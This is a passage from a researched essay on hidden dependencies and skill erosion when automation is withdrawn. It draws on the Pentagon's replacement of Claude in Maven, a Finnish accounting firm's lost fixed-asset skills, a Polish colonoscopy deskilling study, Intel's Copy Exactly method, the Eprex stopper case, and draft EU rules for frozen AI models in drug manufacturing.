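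By September, about 90% of the work had moved, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He told reporters that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the transition had "been great", and that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his remarks.

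On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after Trump's order and about five weeks after the deadline. The BBC could not establish the reason for the delay. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* shows that the Pentagon gave the same statement to a second outlet.

The BBC's sources make Michael's account of Maven harder to accept. Several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran. Several also said that people used Claude through Maven. The BBC does not explicitly say that the late September use was through Maven, but that is the natural reading.

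Both accounts may be partly true. Palantir could have made another model the standard choice months earlier and left Claude available to some users, which an official might reasonably call a completed transition. Some of the BBC's sources were former officials or contractors, whose information may have been out of date. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to say that the replacement was going well. He also did not explain what the 90% referred to. It could have been systems, users or requests, and if it was systems, the remaining 10% might include the most difficult ones.

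Even the word "ceased" may need qualification. On November 20, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". His answer is narrower than the October statement. He had earlier described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws, as a separate matter for the whole government, so perhaps he was allowing for its use.

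The transition was clearly not seamless, but Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months also looks too long for the whole program. Counted from March 2026, the work would have ended between March and September 2027. The Pentagon says it finished in seven months. It decides how quickly to certify its own systems, and within hours of the February order OpenAI had announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Saunders may also have been thinking of a completely new system, while Palantir was changing one component of Maven. Public reports do not show whether the department certified everything to its usual standard or accepted some risk to save time.

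Most of the evidence about the quality of the new arrangement is opinion. In March a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Michael praised Grok's speed. Their comments about Grok don't necessarily conflict, because a model can be both fast and inconsistent, and the two men may have used different versions.

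One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's GenAI.mil platform more than the models on it. People could not build agents there or connect the AI to their email. Restoring Claude without those features would have helped less than the comparison suggests.

### Whether an unknown dependency appeared

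Nearly everything that made the removal slow was foreseeable. By March 19, Reuters had reported on the prompts, the workflows, the certification and the users' attachment to Claude. Palantir may not have had a complete list of these obstacles, but it knew what kind to look for. This is ordinary integration work that any organization faces when it changes deeply connected software.

An unknown dependency would become apparent if Palantir replaced the model, the new system passed its tests, and something then went wrong because of a behavior of Claude's that nobody had noticed. Neither Reuters nor the BBC describes such a case. The closest they come is Grok's inconsistency, but the contractor had recognized that as a difference between the models. A technical surprise might explain the five weeks that remain unaccounted for, but the war could explain them just as easily, as could the hope of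 a deal, since Trump met Anthropic's chief executive twice at the White House the week before the Pentagon's statement.

Probably few such dependencies had formed. Claude Gov had been available for only about a year when the order came. Most of the people who built the workflows were presumably still there, and many users could remember how they had worked before. Claude had also been added to software that existed independently of it. The Fogbank team had almost none of these advantages.

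The lack of reports is still weak evidence. Maven is largely secret, and an official who discovered that a new model had been silently dropping information from target lists would be unlikely to tell a journalist. Many failures would produce believable results, such as the total of 15 crates in the supply office. Users who noticed worse results might conclude that the new model was worse and never find out that a prompt had relied on something Claude did. Some dependencies may not matter for years, until a rare kind of report arrives that Claude used to handle and its successor does not.

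The replacements also have unknown features. In a March 2 memo, Michael warned that Claude was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. If so, replacing Claude changed which hidden features the Pentagon relied on, but the Pentagon still knew about as little about them as before.

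### One model for another

The Excel users are the only people in these accounts who clearly went back to working by hand, and they did so only for some tasks. Most of the work went to other AI systems. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor with ten portfolio companies that had stopped using Claude for defense work and were all replacing it with another service. The removal therefore shows a good deal about changing suppliers but very little about whether the Pentagon could do the same work without AI. Working without AI would have been a much harder test, especially in wartime, because Claude was helping staff search more data than they could easily read.

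Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since the model might have fallen behind its rivals, and that the department now wanted several. Using several models could also reduce hidden dependencies. A team that regularly runs the same workflow on three models will soon notice a prompt that works on only one of them. Similarly, Thompson's circuits became more robust when he evolved them on five chips.

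Buying three models would not have this effect on its own. Michael said ChatGPT and Grok had different strengths for different missions. If the users on each mission settle on one model, they will adjust their prompts and habits to it, and the Pentagon will have several workflows that each depend on a single supplier. Losing one supplier would then disrupt less of the department's work, but the people who relied on it would have to go through much the same process again.

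## Human skill after automation is withdrawn: an accounting firm and an endoscopy study

Reporters found only a few Pentagon staff who went back to working by hand after losing Claude. A group of accountants in Finland had to do a whole area of their work by hand when their employer withdrew the software that had handled it, and they found that they no longer knew how. This is skill erosion, the loss of a person's or organization's ability to do a task because automation has been doing it. A study of bowel examinations in Poland suggests that experienced doctors may also do worse without AI within months of getting used to it, though the results have other possible explanations.

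### What the accounting software did

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and two colleagues first described the accounting firm, under an invented name, in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), which they wrote with a fifth researcher, adds more interviews and a theory of what went wrong.

The firm has nearly 1,000 employees, and its services include doing the accounts of other companies. The software managed these clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Accountants spread the cost of such assets over several years, and each year's share is called depreciation. In Finland, a company can record depreciation in its accounts but leave some of it "on the shelf", deducting it from taxable income in a later year.

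Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company records €2,500 a year in depreciation for a machine but claims only €2,000 on its tax return. After two years, it has €1,000 in unclaimed depreciation for that machine alone, and somebody has to keep track of it. If nobody does, the accounts and tax returns stop matching, and after several years the reason is hard to trace.

With the software, an accountant only had to enter what each item cost and how to depreciate it. The program calculated both sets of figures, laid them out exactly like the official tax form, and drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants rarely opened its help function, which explained the calculations.

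This was conventional software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call it "cognitive automation", a term they use for both programs that follow fixed rules and systems that learn. The case therefore shows what can happen when people stop doing a difficult task, whether or not an AI has taken it over.

The firm installed the software in 2008 and dropped it in 2015, according to the 2023 paper. The 2018 paper says the firm used it for over a decade, but the 2023 paper's dates are more precise and probably right. Managers dropped the software because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole company, not because it had failed. They did not realize how much of the asset work it did or how heavily the accountants relied on it. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage them in Excel.

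### What the accountants could no longer do

The accountants had a chance to ask for features before the switch, but they could not say what they needed. One said they "did not even know" some of what the old program had been doing. The planners left out what they called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences to the assets. Nobody took over this job by hand because nobody knew it existed.

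Nothing looked wrong at first, but some months later the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match. By the time the accountants found the cause, two years of allocations were missing. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures at all.

The firm had assigned one accountant to track rule changes and tell the others about them. This accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon after the switch. The firm then had to hire consultants from the old program's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. According to one accountant, this saved the firm from penalties.

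One of the three people in the 2018 study who had worked with both systems had no skill to lose, because she had never managed fixed assets without the software. She had attended training on new tax rules but paid little attention, because the program would apply the rules anyway. If a firm automates a task for long enough, everyone who does it will be in her position.

Part of the trouble was poor planning, as with Fogbank. Even an expert would have found the work slow in Excel, and a better list of what the old program did would have prevented the missing allocations. But the accountants who used the program every day did not know enough about the task to write that list.

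### Why nobody noticed the loss

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case as a loop in which each step makes the next more likely:

1. The task is tedious and difficult, so the accountants rely on the software.
2. The software gets everything right, so they stop worrying about it.
3. They pay less attention to what it is doing, to changes in the law and to the reports it produces.
4. Without practice, they forget what they knew, or never learn it. The reports stay correct, so nobody notices.
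5. The task would now be harder to do by hand, so they rely on the software even more, and the loop returns to step 2.

The interviews give good evidence for the middle of the loop. One accountant said there "was no danger" because the software worked. Another copied the software's suggested answers when the tax office had questions. When the head of the unit asked where certain numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant told her they came from the software's report.

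A second loop involved the managers. The software saved time and caused no visible problems, so they saw little reason to spend money on maintaining a skill that nobody seemed to need. They encouraged the accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and they never tested what anyone knew. This left the accountants with even less reason to practice.

The help function may have contributed, even though it could have taught the accountants how the program worked. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think it mainly reassured them that they could look up an explanation if they ever needed one. Explanations in an automated system may therefore do little for users' skills unless somebody makes the users read them.

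The evidence is weakest for the last step of the loop. The software did nearly all of the work from the start, so the accountants could hardly have come to rely on it more. After the switch they pleaded with managers to automate the task again, which fits the theory, but skilled accountants might have done the same because the work is so tedious.

The theory also rests on one firm and mostly on what interviewees remembered. The researchers interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had lost skill themselves. Nobody had tested those four before the firm installed the software or after the software was gone. The missing allocations are stronger evidence than the interviews, because the tax agency and the clients noticed the mismatches independently.

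### How the firm relearned the work

The accountants could still open the old program offline and look at past reports for long-standing clients. They copied its tax forms into Excel, tried to work out how it had produced the figures, and compared its old results with their own new calculations. This was enough to solve some of the simpler cases.

The accountants learned the rest by studying tax law and the program's manual, and by asking colleagues in other departments how to interpret the rules. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to courses at the Chamber of Commerce, which this time were compulsory. It also had them write manuals for whoever would do the work next. Fixed assets had been a small part of one accountant's job and became most of it.

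The researchers judged from interviews that the accountants' skills were clearly improving by the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch. The interviews do not establish when, or whether, anyone returned to the 2008 level. Without waiting to see whether skills fully recovered, the firm tried to automate the more repetitive parts of the work again in the new system.

*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the old software had been highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency. He may be right. The firm had seven years of faster and more accurate work, followed by about two difficult years. Neither paper gives figures for what the firm saved or spent, so outsiders cannot calculate the net benefit. Letting a skill go is sensible when nobody will need it again, but the accountants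 still needed theirs because they were legally responsible for reports that they could no longer check.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, often to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

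Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that started using such a system in late 2021. The centers were taking part in a trial that randomly assigned the days on which the AI was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the AI-free days with those from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after its introduction to give the doctors time to get used to it.

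The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

| Period | AI during the examination | Colonoscopies | Doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The main result is that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in the 1,443 examinations without AI. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size is very uncertain. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. If the doctors had kept their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

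A doctor could easily miss such a change. On average, each of the 19 doctors did about 42 of the examinations in the first period. They would find adenomas in about 12 of those patients at the old detection rate and about 9 at the new one. Nobody could tell from that difference whether a doctor was getting worse or had seen a few healthier patients. The accountants, by contrast, had a tax agency to tell them that something was wrong.

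### Other explanations for the drop

More than the AI changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may examine each patient faster and find less. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

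Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The adjustment for age and sex accounts for some of this, but it only separates patients under 60 from older ones. For more than a third of the patients, nobody had recorded why they needed the examination. Budzyń and colleagues discuss most of these problems. They add that the largest falls in detection were at the two centers with the highest starting rates, which might have been unusually high by chance.

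An analysis of 20 randomized trials had found that AI raises the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, slightly less than the 28.4% before they had it. This difference could be chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become worse even with AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. A change in the patients would explain both this fall and the fall in examinations without AI more simply, but it would have to be a change that age and sex do not capture.

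It is also doubtful that these doctors forgot how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time did not cause the drop, because people with so much experience are unlikely to change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes a real loss of skill unlikely. They also suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less focused and motivated without it. A doctor could perhaps correct such a lapse of attention much faster than the accountants relearned tax law.

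In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an eye-tracking study that supports this explanation. Doctors' eyes traveled less over the bowel wall when they had AI, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that "skill reallocation" is a better description than deskilling, because doctors who let AI spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues think this shift is harmful only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off.

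The letter includes no measurements of where the doctors' attention went. In the original study, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which fits the letter's argument. But these rates are based on only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a harmful change.

Healthcare in Europe (2025) quoted a comment calling the study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. The researchers were more cautious in their reply to the letters. They described their work as hypothesis-generating and said the field now needed trials to find out whether the effect was real.

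The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a longer study that found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one center for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, even in examinations without AI. Those who started lower did not improve significantly or get worse.

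This study has weaknesses too, since it covered a single center and some of the researchers had developed the AI system. The editorial says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which would help explain the contrast between the studies, but all 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced. Both results could be correct if AI distracts doctors at first and they adjust within a year or two. The results could also differ because the Polish drop had little to do with AI.

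*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper that relies on the Polish study among others, calls the overall evidence for skill loss "convergent rather than conclusive". That seems fair, since the accounting case shows reasonably clearly that people can lose a skill to automation over seven years, but the Polish study leaves open whether doctors can start to lose one in three months.

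### Whether the skills came back

Neither the Polish study nor the longer one measured recovery after AI was withdrawn, because it stayed in use. In Poland, doctors who worked without it one day might have it again the next. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe reduced performance "following AI withdrawal", but this refers to days when the system was off. Nobody removed it for several months to see whether the detection rate returned to 28%. The accountants did lose their software permanently, but the evidence of their recovery comes from interviews with them and their managers.

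In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) complains that organizations tend to assume people's abilities will return by themselves once an AI system is gone, and that there is very little evidence of what happens. The only study he cites on whether abilities return is the 2018 paper about the accountants.

Measuring recovery in colonoscopy would be fairly easy, though it would take many patients. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 820 examinations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 22.4% back to 28.4%. The four Polish centers together did about that many in three months, so they could have detected a full recovery by comparing one quarter with the next, but not one week with the next.

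People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. Margondai and colleagues accept this but point out that in urgent work the delay is itself a failure. The accounting firm could correct its reports later and avoid penalties, but if a doctor misses an adenoma, the patient may not have another colonoscopy for years.

### A lost skill and an unknown dependency

The accountants had forgotten something that other people still knew. They could read the tax law, take a course, ask a colleague or hire the maker of the old software. The missing allocation surprised them, but the consultants knew about it and some programmer had deliberately put it into the program, so it was not an unknown dependency. If the Polish doctors did get worse, they too could relearn from textbooks and colleagues who had never used AI.

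The Fogbank team had nowhere to look up the impurity and nobody to ask about it. Users of an AI system would face the same problem if the system had found a useful setting for reasons its makers never learned. The users could call in consultants from the company that built it, as the accountants did, but the consultants might be unable to explain the setting.

Skill erosion still makes an unknown dependency harder to find, partly because skilled people are more likely to spot when something is odd. A good accountant would have seen that the depreciation differences were missing before the tax agency did. Similarly, an operator who has made a material for years may notice that a batch looks or behaves differently even though it passes every test.

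Skilled people may also keep the process working through habits they don't know are important, as people did in Collins's laboratories. If automation takes over the job and the last people with such a habit leave, their successors can relearn everything in the textbooks and still lack the habit, because textbooks and courses like the one at the Chamber of Commerce can only teach what somebody knows to be part of the job.

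Finally, when people are out of practice, everyone has a ready explanation for failure. Suppose a factory withdraws its AI system, a crew takes over and the first batch is bad. The crew may have made a mistake, or the process may need something that the AI had been providing without anyone knowing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers think there is a 10% chance of such a missing requirement, and that every batch will fail without it. Otherwise, a skilled crew spoils 5% of its batches and a rusty crew spoils 50%. The chance that something is missing then rises with each bad batch:

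| Bad batches in a row | Skilled crew | Rusty crew |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 69% | 18% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 47% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 78% |

The engineers should suspect the process after one bad batch from the skilled crew. With the rusty crew, they need five bad batches to be at least as sure, and in the meantime they will probably send everyone for more training. With real crews, they would need even longer to gather the evidence, because someone who has learned a step wrongly will spoil every batch in the same way. The engineers would learn more by bringing back one experienced operator and seeing whether that person's batches also failed.

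## How chip and drug makers handle features they have not identified

An engineer can find the cause of a bad batch more easily if little has changed since the last good one. Intel applies this idea by copying a working chip factory down to its pipes. Drug regulators let companies change how they make a biological drug, but require them to compare the product before and after. Both methods are meant to protect against features nobody has identified, but the drug Eprex shows how such a feature can still get past them.

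### Why Intel's new factories made worse chips

A chip factory's yield is the share of its chips that work. In the 1980s Intel's yield fell predictably whenever the company moved a new technology from development to a factory, and then slowly recovered. The shape this made on a graph became known as the "Intel U". Intel (1998), an issue of the company's technology journal, describes the problem and the cure. In it, Chris McDonald, a manager who had helped start up Intel's factory in Ireland, explains the cure in detail.

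Intel had been treating each transfer as a chance to make improvements. It had to prove the product's quality again anyway, so engineers might choose newer machines or change the recipe. This worked while the processes were simple. By the time the smallest features on a chip were about one micron (a thousandth of a millimeter), Intel was checking that the finished chips matched, but it still allowed changes to the process. Two factories that made many changes needed several months of emergency work to catch up with a third. In the next generation, a reliability fault delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to match.

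Chips had become sensitive to things that engineers used to ignore, such as barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode, a detail few specifications would mention, had a catastrophic effect.

Making many changes at once also made faults harder to trace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new factory differs from the old one in 40 ways, and that either one difference or two acting together ruined the chips. The engineers then have 820 possible causes to consider (40 single differences and 780 pairs). If the factories differ in only two ways, they have three.

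### Copying everything that might matter

Intel introduced its Copy Exactly method in the early 1990s for chips with half-micron features. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process or how people ran it, unless this was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming competitive benefit. European factories could use the local mains voltage, for example. The factories even had the same paint and floor tiles, according to Craig Barrett, a former Intel chief executive, in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a transcript from Stanford's entrepreneurship program.

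The principle is that people who don't fully know what causes a result should copy everything that might matter. In the notation of the bakery example, this keeps *z* at *z*₀ without anyone having to know what *z* is.

Intel checked the copy at four levels:

| Level | At Intel | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Gas flows, temperatures, pressures, even the number of bends in a pipe | Flour, water, oven and plumbing |
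| Result of each step | Thickness or composition of a film | Height of the risen dough |
| Group of steps | Electrical test structures | A small test roll |
| Product | The finished chip | The loaf |

Engineers ran statistical tests at each level and moved on only when the two factories matched. If they didn't match, the engineers had to find the cause. They were not allowed to compensate by changing another setting, because that could disturb something nobody was measuring. The baker compensated in this way by letting the dough rise for longer, which corrected the height of the loaves but left the water wrong.

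The company did not let engineers use a different pump with fewer bends in the pipe, though some thought this would be fine if the pressure stayed the same. Two setups can give the same pressure in steady operation but behave differently as they start up or age.

Under Copy Exactly, any engineer could propose an improvement to a change control board, but every site had to adopt it together, normally within a week. The first machine of each kind in a new factory also counted as a change, so engineers had to list how it differed from the original, what risk the differences posed and how they would correct them. Suppliers had to introduce their own improvements on the development line first.

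Intel reports that two new factories matched the yields of the development line, and that later factories routinely did so from their first test wafers. The method also made faults easier to trace. Engineers once found a subtle fault in the chips' metal wiring, and they only had to review the known differences and look for copying errors, because nearly everything else was identical. This left two possible causes, and within a week an experiment traced the fault to a mistyped entry in a recipe. Intel thought the search would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

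These are Intel's own results, and they compare one generation of chips with another, not similar factories with and without Copy Exactly. Intel was also reorganizing how its factories worked together, so Copy Exactly may not account for all of the improvement. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, likewise blames the trouble at one micron on "uncontrolled engineering innovation", but he also worked for Intel.

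### What exact copying costs

Intel trained its engineers to improve things and rewarded them for it, so many disliked having to copy. Barrett said the common recipe "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they want to adjust their own factory. A site cannot adopt a good idea until every site can, and an idea that would help only one site may never be used. Intel claims improvement did not slow overall, because each site also received the others' ideas. That is plausible for factories that make the same product, but less so where local conditions differ a lot.

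Exact copying also reproduces mistakes. Intel found that the technology's known weaknesses appeared at both the old and new sites. It saw this as an advantage, since its engineers could work on the old problems without dealing with new ones. But if the original has a fault that takes five years to appear, every copy will have it.

McDonald warned against using Copy Exactly while a technology is still in development, when engineers need to experiment, and against spending money to match things that have no effect. The second warning is hard to follow when nobody knows which things those are. The paint probably had no effect, but Copy Exactly did not require anyone to prove that.

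The method also needs a working original to copy. Under Intel's rules, engineers would have had to justify purifying more thoroughly in the new Fogbank plant than in the old one, but Y-12 had already dismantled the old plant.

### Comparing a biological drug with itself

Biological drugs are usually large molecules made by living cells. A small change in the process can alter how a molecule folds or what is attached to it, and a patient's immune system may react to a difference that laboratory tests miss. But drug makers can't keep the process the same forever, because suppliers close and demand grows.

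The international guideline for such changes is known as Q5E. It comes from the ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. According to EMA's *ICH Q5E Biotechnological/biological products subject to changes in their manufacturing process*, a web page of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the aim is to collect evidence that a change will not harm the drug's quality, safety or efficacy. The comparison, called a comparability exercise, works roughly like this:

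1. The company considers which properties of the drug the change could affect, and at which steps.
2. It measures these properties in the product from before and after the change.
3. It judges from existing knowledge whether any differences could matter to patients.
4. If laboratory measurements can't settle this, it runs further studies in animals or people.

The two versions have to be highly similar, and the company has to know enough to predict that any remaining differences will do no harm. Under the guideline, a drug's ordinary specification is generally not enough for this comparison, because its tests confirm routine quality and do not describe the product fully. The purer Fogbank could have passed a purity test but would have been more likely to fail a broad comparison with the old material.

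The first step is the weak point, because a company may not choose a test that would reveal an effect it does not suspect.

### Eprex and the rubber stopper

Eprex is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells. Many people with chronic kidney disease take it for anemia. Until 1998 its maker, a Johnson & Johnson company, stabilized it with albumin, a protein from human blood. The company then replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a detergent, in most countries outside the United States because of a hypothetical risk of infection. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* says the worry was Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder.

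In the decade before the change, doctors had linked manufactured erythropoietin to only three cases of antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia in kidney patients. In this illness, the immune system makes antibodies against the drug that also block the patient's own erythropoietin, and the marrow almost stops making red cells. Cases increased from 1998 onward. In *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, Boven, Stryker and colleagues (2005) attributed 206 cases up to mid-2004 to Eprex. Nearly all of these patients had injected the drug under the skin, and the route was unknown for the rest. The researchers found no cases among patients who had received it only into a vein.

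The company checked its manufacturing process and the filled syringes and found nothing irregular that could explain the illness. Then an experimental laboratory test showed traces of extra compounds from the rubber stoppers in some syringes. Eprex syringes had contained rubber stoppers since 1994, but the compounds did not appear when the drug contained albumin. Polysorbate 80 had apparently drawn them out of the rubber. In mice, the compounds strengthened the immune response to an egg protein injected with them.

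If this explanation is right, Eprex had been safe partly because albumin did not draw anything out of the stopper. The company did not know that the drug's safety depended on this when it changed the stabilizer for a sensible reason.

The company began to introduce stoppers with a protective coating in 2001, so for a few years patients were using several forms of the drug. Boven and colleagues compared them using patient-years, where one patient-year means one person using the drug for a year:

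| Eprex injected under the skin, 2001–2003 | Patient-years | Cases | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate 80, syringe with uncoated stopper | 308,232 | 142 | 4.61 |
| Polysorbate 80, syringe with coated stopper | 38,608 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Polysorbate 80, vial | 27,794 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Albumin | 42,305 | 2 | 0.47 |

The case rate with uncoated stoppers was about 17 times the rate with coated ones. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3 to 707, because there was only one case with coated stoppers. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Boven and colleagues also attributed 25 cases in patients who had used both kinds of syringe to the uncoated stopper. That choice favors their explanation, but excluding those patients lowers the ratio only to 15.

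### How far the cause is settled

The main rival explanation is that the new formula was less stable. Warm storage could have made the drug's molecules clump, and the immune system may react to clumps. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)*, a 2020 case report, still gives both explanations.

A rough check using the table suggests that the formula alone is unlikely to be the cause. If it were, the vials and coated syringes should have been about as dangerous as the uncoated syringes. At the uncoated syringes' rate of 4.61 cases per 10,000 patient-years, the vials and coated syringes together would have produced about 31 cases, but they produced two.

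The test is imperfect because the company was also promoting better cold storage during these years, which could have reduced clumping just as the coated stoppers arrived. Colder storage could equally have reduced leaching, which also increased with heat. Nor can the overall fall in cases be used to tell which explanation is right, because in December 2002 European authorities told doctors to stop giving kidney patients Eprex under the skin, which would have reduced cases whatever the cause.

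*Trace Levels of Innate Immune Response Modulating Impurities (IIRMIs)* (2010) raises a third possibility. In mice, tiny amounts of bacterial-type contaminants in the drug were enough to lower red cell levels. The paper calls the exact combination of factors behind the Eprex cases "still unresolved". Even with uncoated stoppers, fewer than one patient in 2,000 fell ill each year, so something else must have made those few vulnerable. Boven and colleagues suggest that few patients have immune cells that can recognize erythropoietin.

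Johnson & Johnson funded the study by Boven and colleagues, employed some of its researchers, and had a reason to prefer a cause that a new stopper could fix. But the fix seems to have worked. Authorities later allowed injection under the skin again, and *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* (2023) reports that the illness became rare after the company reformulated Eprex. Leaching from the uncoated stoppers was probably the main cause, though nobody has shown exactly how it made patients ill.

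A comparability exercise might not have caught the problem. Even at the rate for uncoated stoppers, a company would need to follow about 6,500 patients for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Laboratory tests could have detected the rubber compounds with far less effort, but only if somebody had looked for them. FDA published the American edition of the guideline, *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process*, in 2005, seven years after the stabilizer changed. Companies now know to check for substances that leach from packaging, but that check protects them only against a known cause.

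Another version of the drug, HX575, later had trouble with a different part of the syringe. According to *Evaluation of the safety and immunogenicity of subcutaneous HX575 epoetin alfa*, researchers stopped a trial early after two patients developed antibodies that blocked the drug. Investigators found clumped protein in a few syringes and named tungsten as the possible cause. The tungsten had come from the heat-resistant pins used to make the glass syringes. This makes clumping a more plausible cause of such antibodies, but it doesn't show that clumping caused the Eprex cases.

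### What a frozen AI model keeps fixed

A factory could apply Intel's principle to AI by freezing a model and its inputs and requiring approval for every change to either. Draft European rules for drug factories come close to this. They would become Annex 22 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice and would cover AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. *Annex 22*, as published by PIC/S, an international network of inspectors, would allow only models that don't learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says factories should not use large language models for such critical work.

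Before using the model, the factory would have to put it, the system around it and the whole process under change control. If staff changed any of these, or even the physical objects the model examines, they would have to consider retesting the model and justify any decision not to. They would also monitor its performance and its inputs for gradual changes. The draft gives the example of deteriorating lighting, which could affect a model that inspects vials by camera.

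Other parts of the draft would help people investigate a failure. The factory would keep the test data and, where relevant, the test objects, which could serve as reference samples. It would also record which features of the test data led the model to each decision, so an expert could notice, for example, that the model was rejecting vials because of a shadow. A model would also have to perform at least as well as the process it replaced, so the factory would need to measure the old process first.

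These are sensible protections, but under the draft an expert is also expected to describe all the common and rare variations in the model's inputs, which is impossible for a variation nobody has thought of. Change control is better suited to unknown dependencies, because staff can record that they replaced a lamp without knowing whether the lamp matters.

Requiring the same output every time makes faults easier to trace but doesn't prevent hidden dependencies. A vial inspection model can give repeatable answers and still depend on the lamp. A language model can also be frozen, as the Pentagon's copies of Claude were until someone replaced them. The exclusion of language models must therefore be justified by other concerns, such as outputs that vary and are hard to test.

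Regulators may soften this exclusion. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many companies objected to a categorical ban and wanted rules based on the risk of each use. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the EMA was reconsidering its position and planned a workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026, to discuss possible safeguards. The draft was still not in force in August, according to *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from the software company IntuitionLabs.

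### Updates and continuous tuning

A factory can keep a model frozen only if the model's supplier cooperates. Scilife, which sells quality-management software, describes a camera system that inspects vials reliably for a year before a routine update replaces its model. The screens look the same, but the factory has never tested the new model. Scilife points out that existing EU rules for computerized systems already require the factory to control this change. To do that, the factory has to find out about the update, preferably while it can still run the old and new models side by side.

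The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken a more permissive approach to AI in medical devices, such as software that marks growths during a colonoscopy. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) shows how regulators can plan for updates, although it does not cover AI that controls drug manufacturing. In its plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. Vecchione's report on an earlier version, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the same three parts. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still need one.

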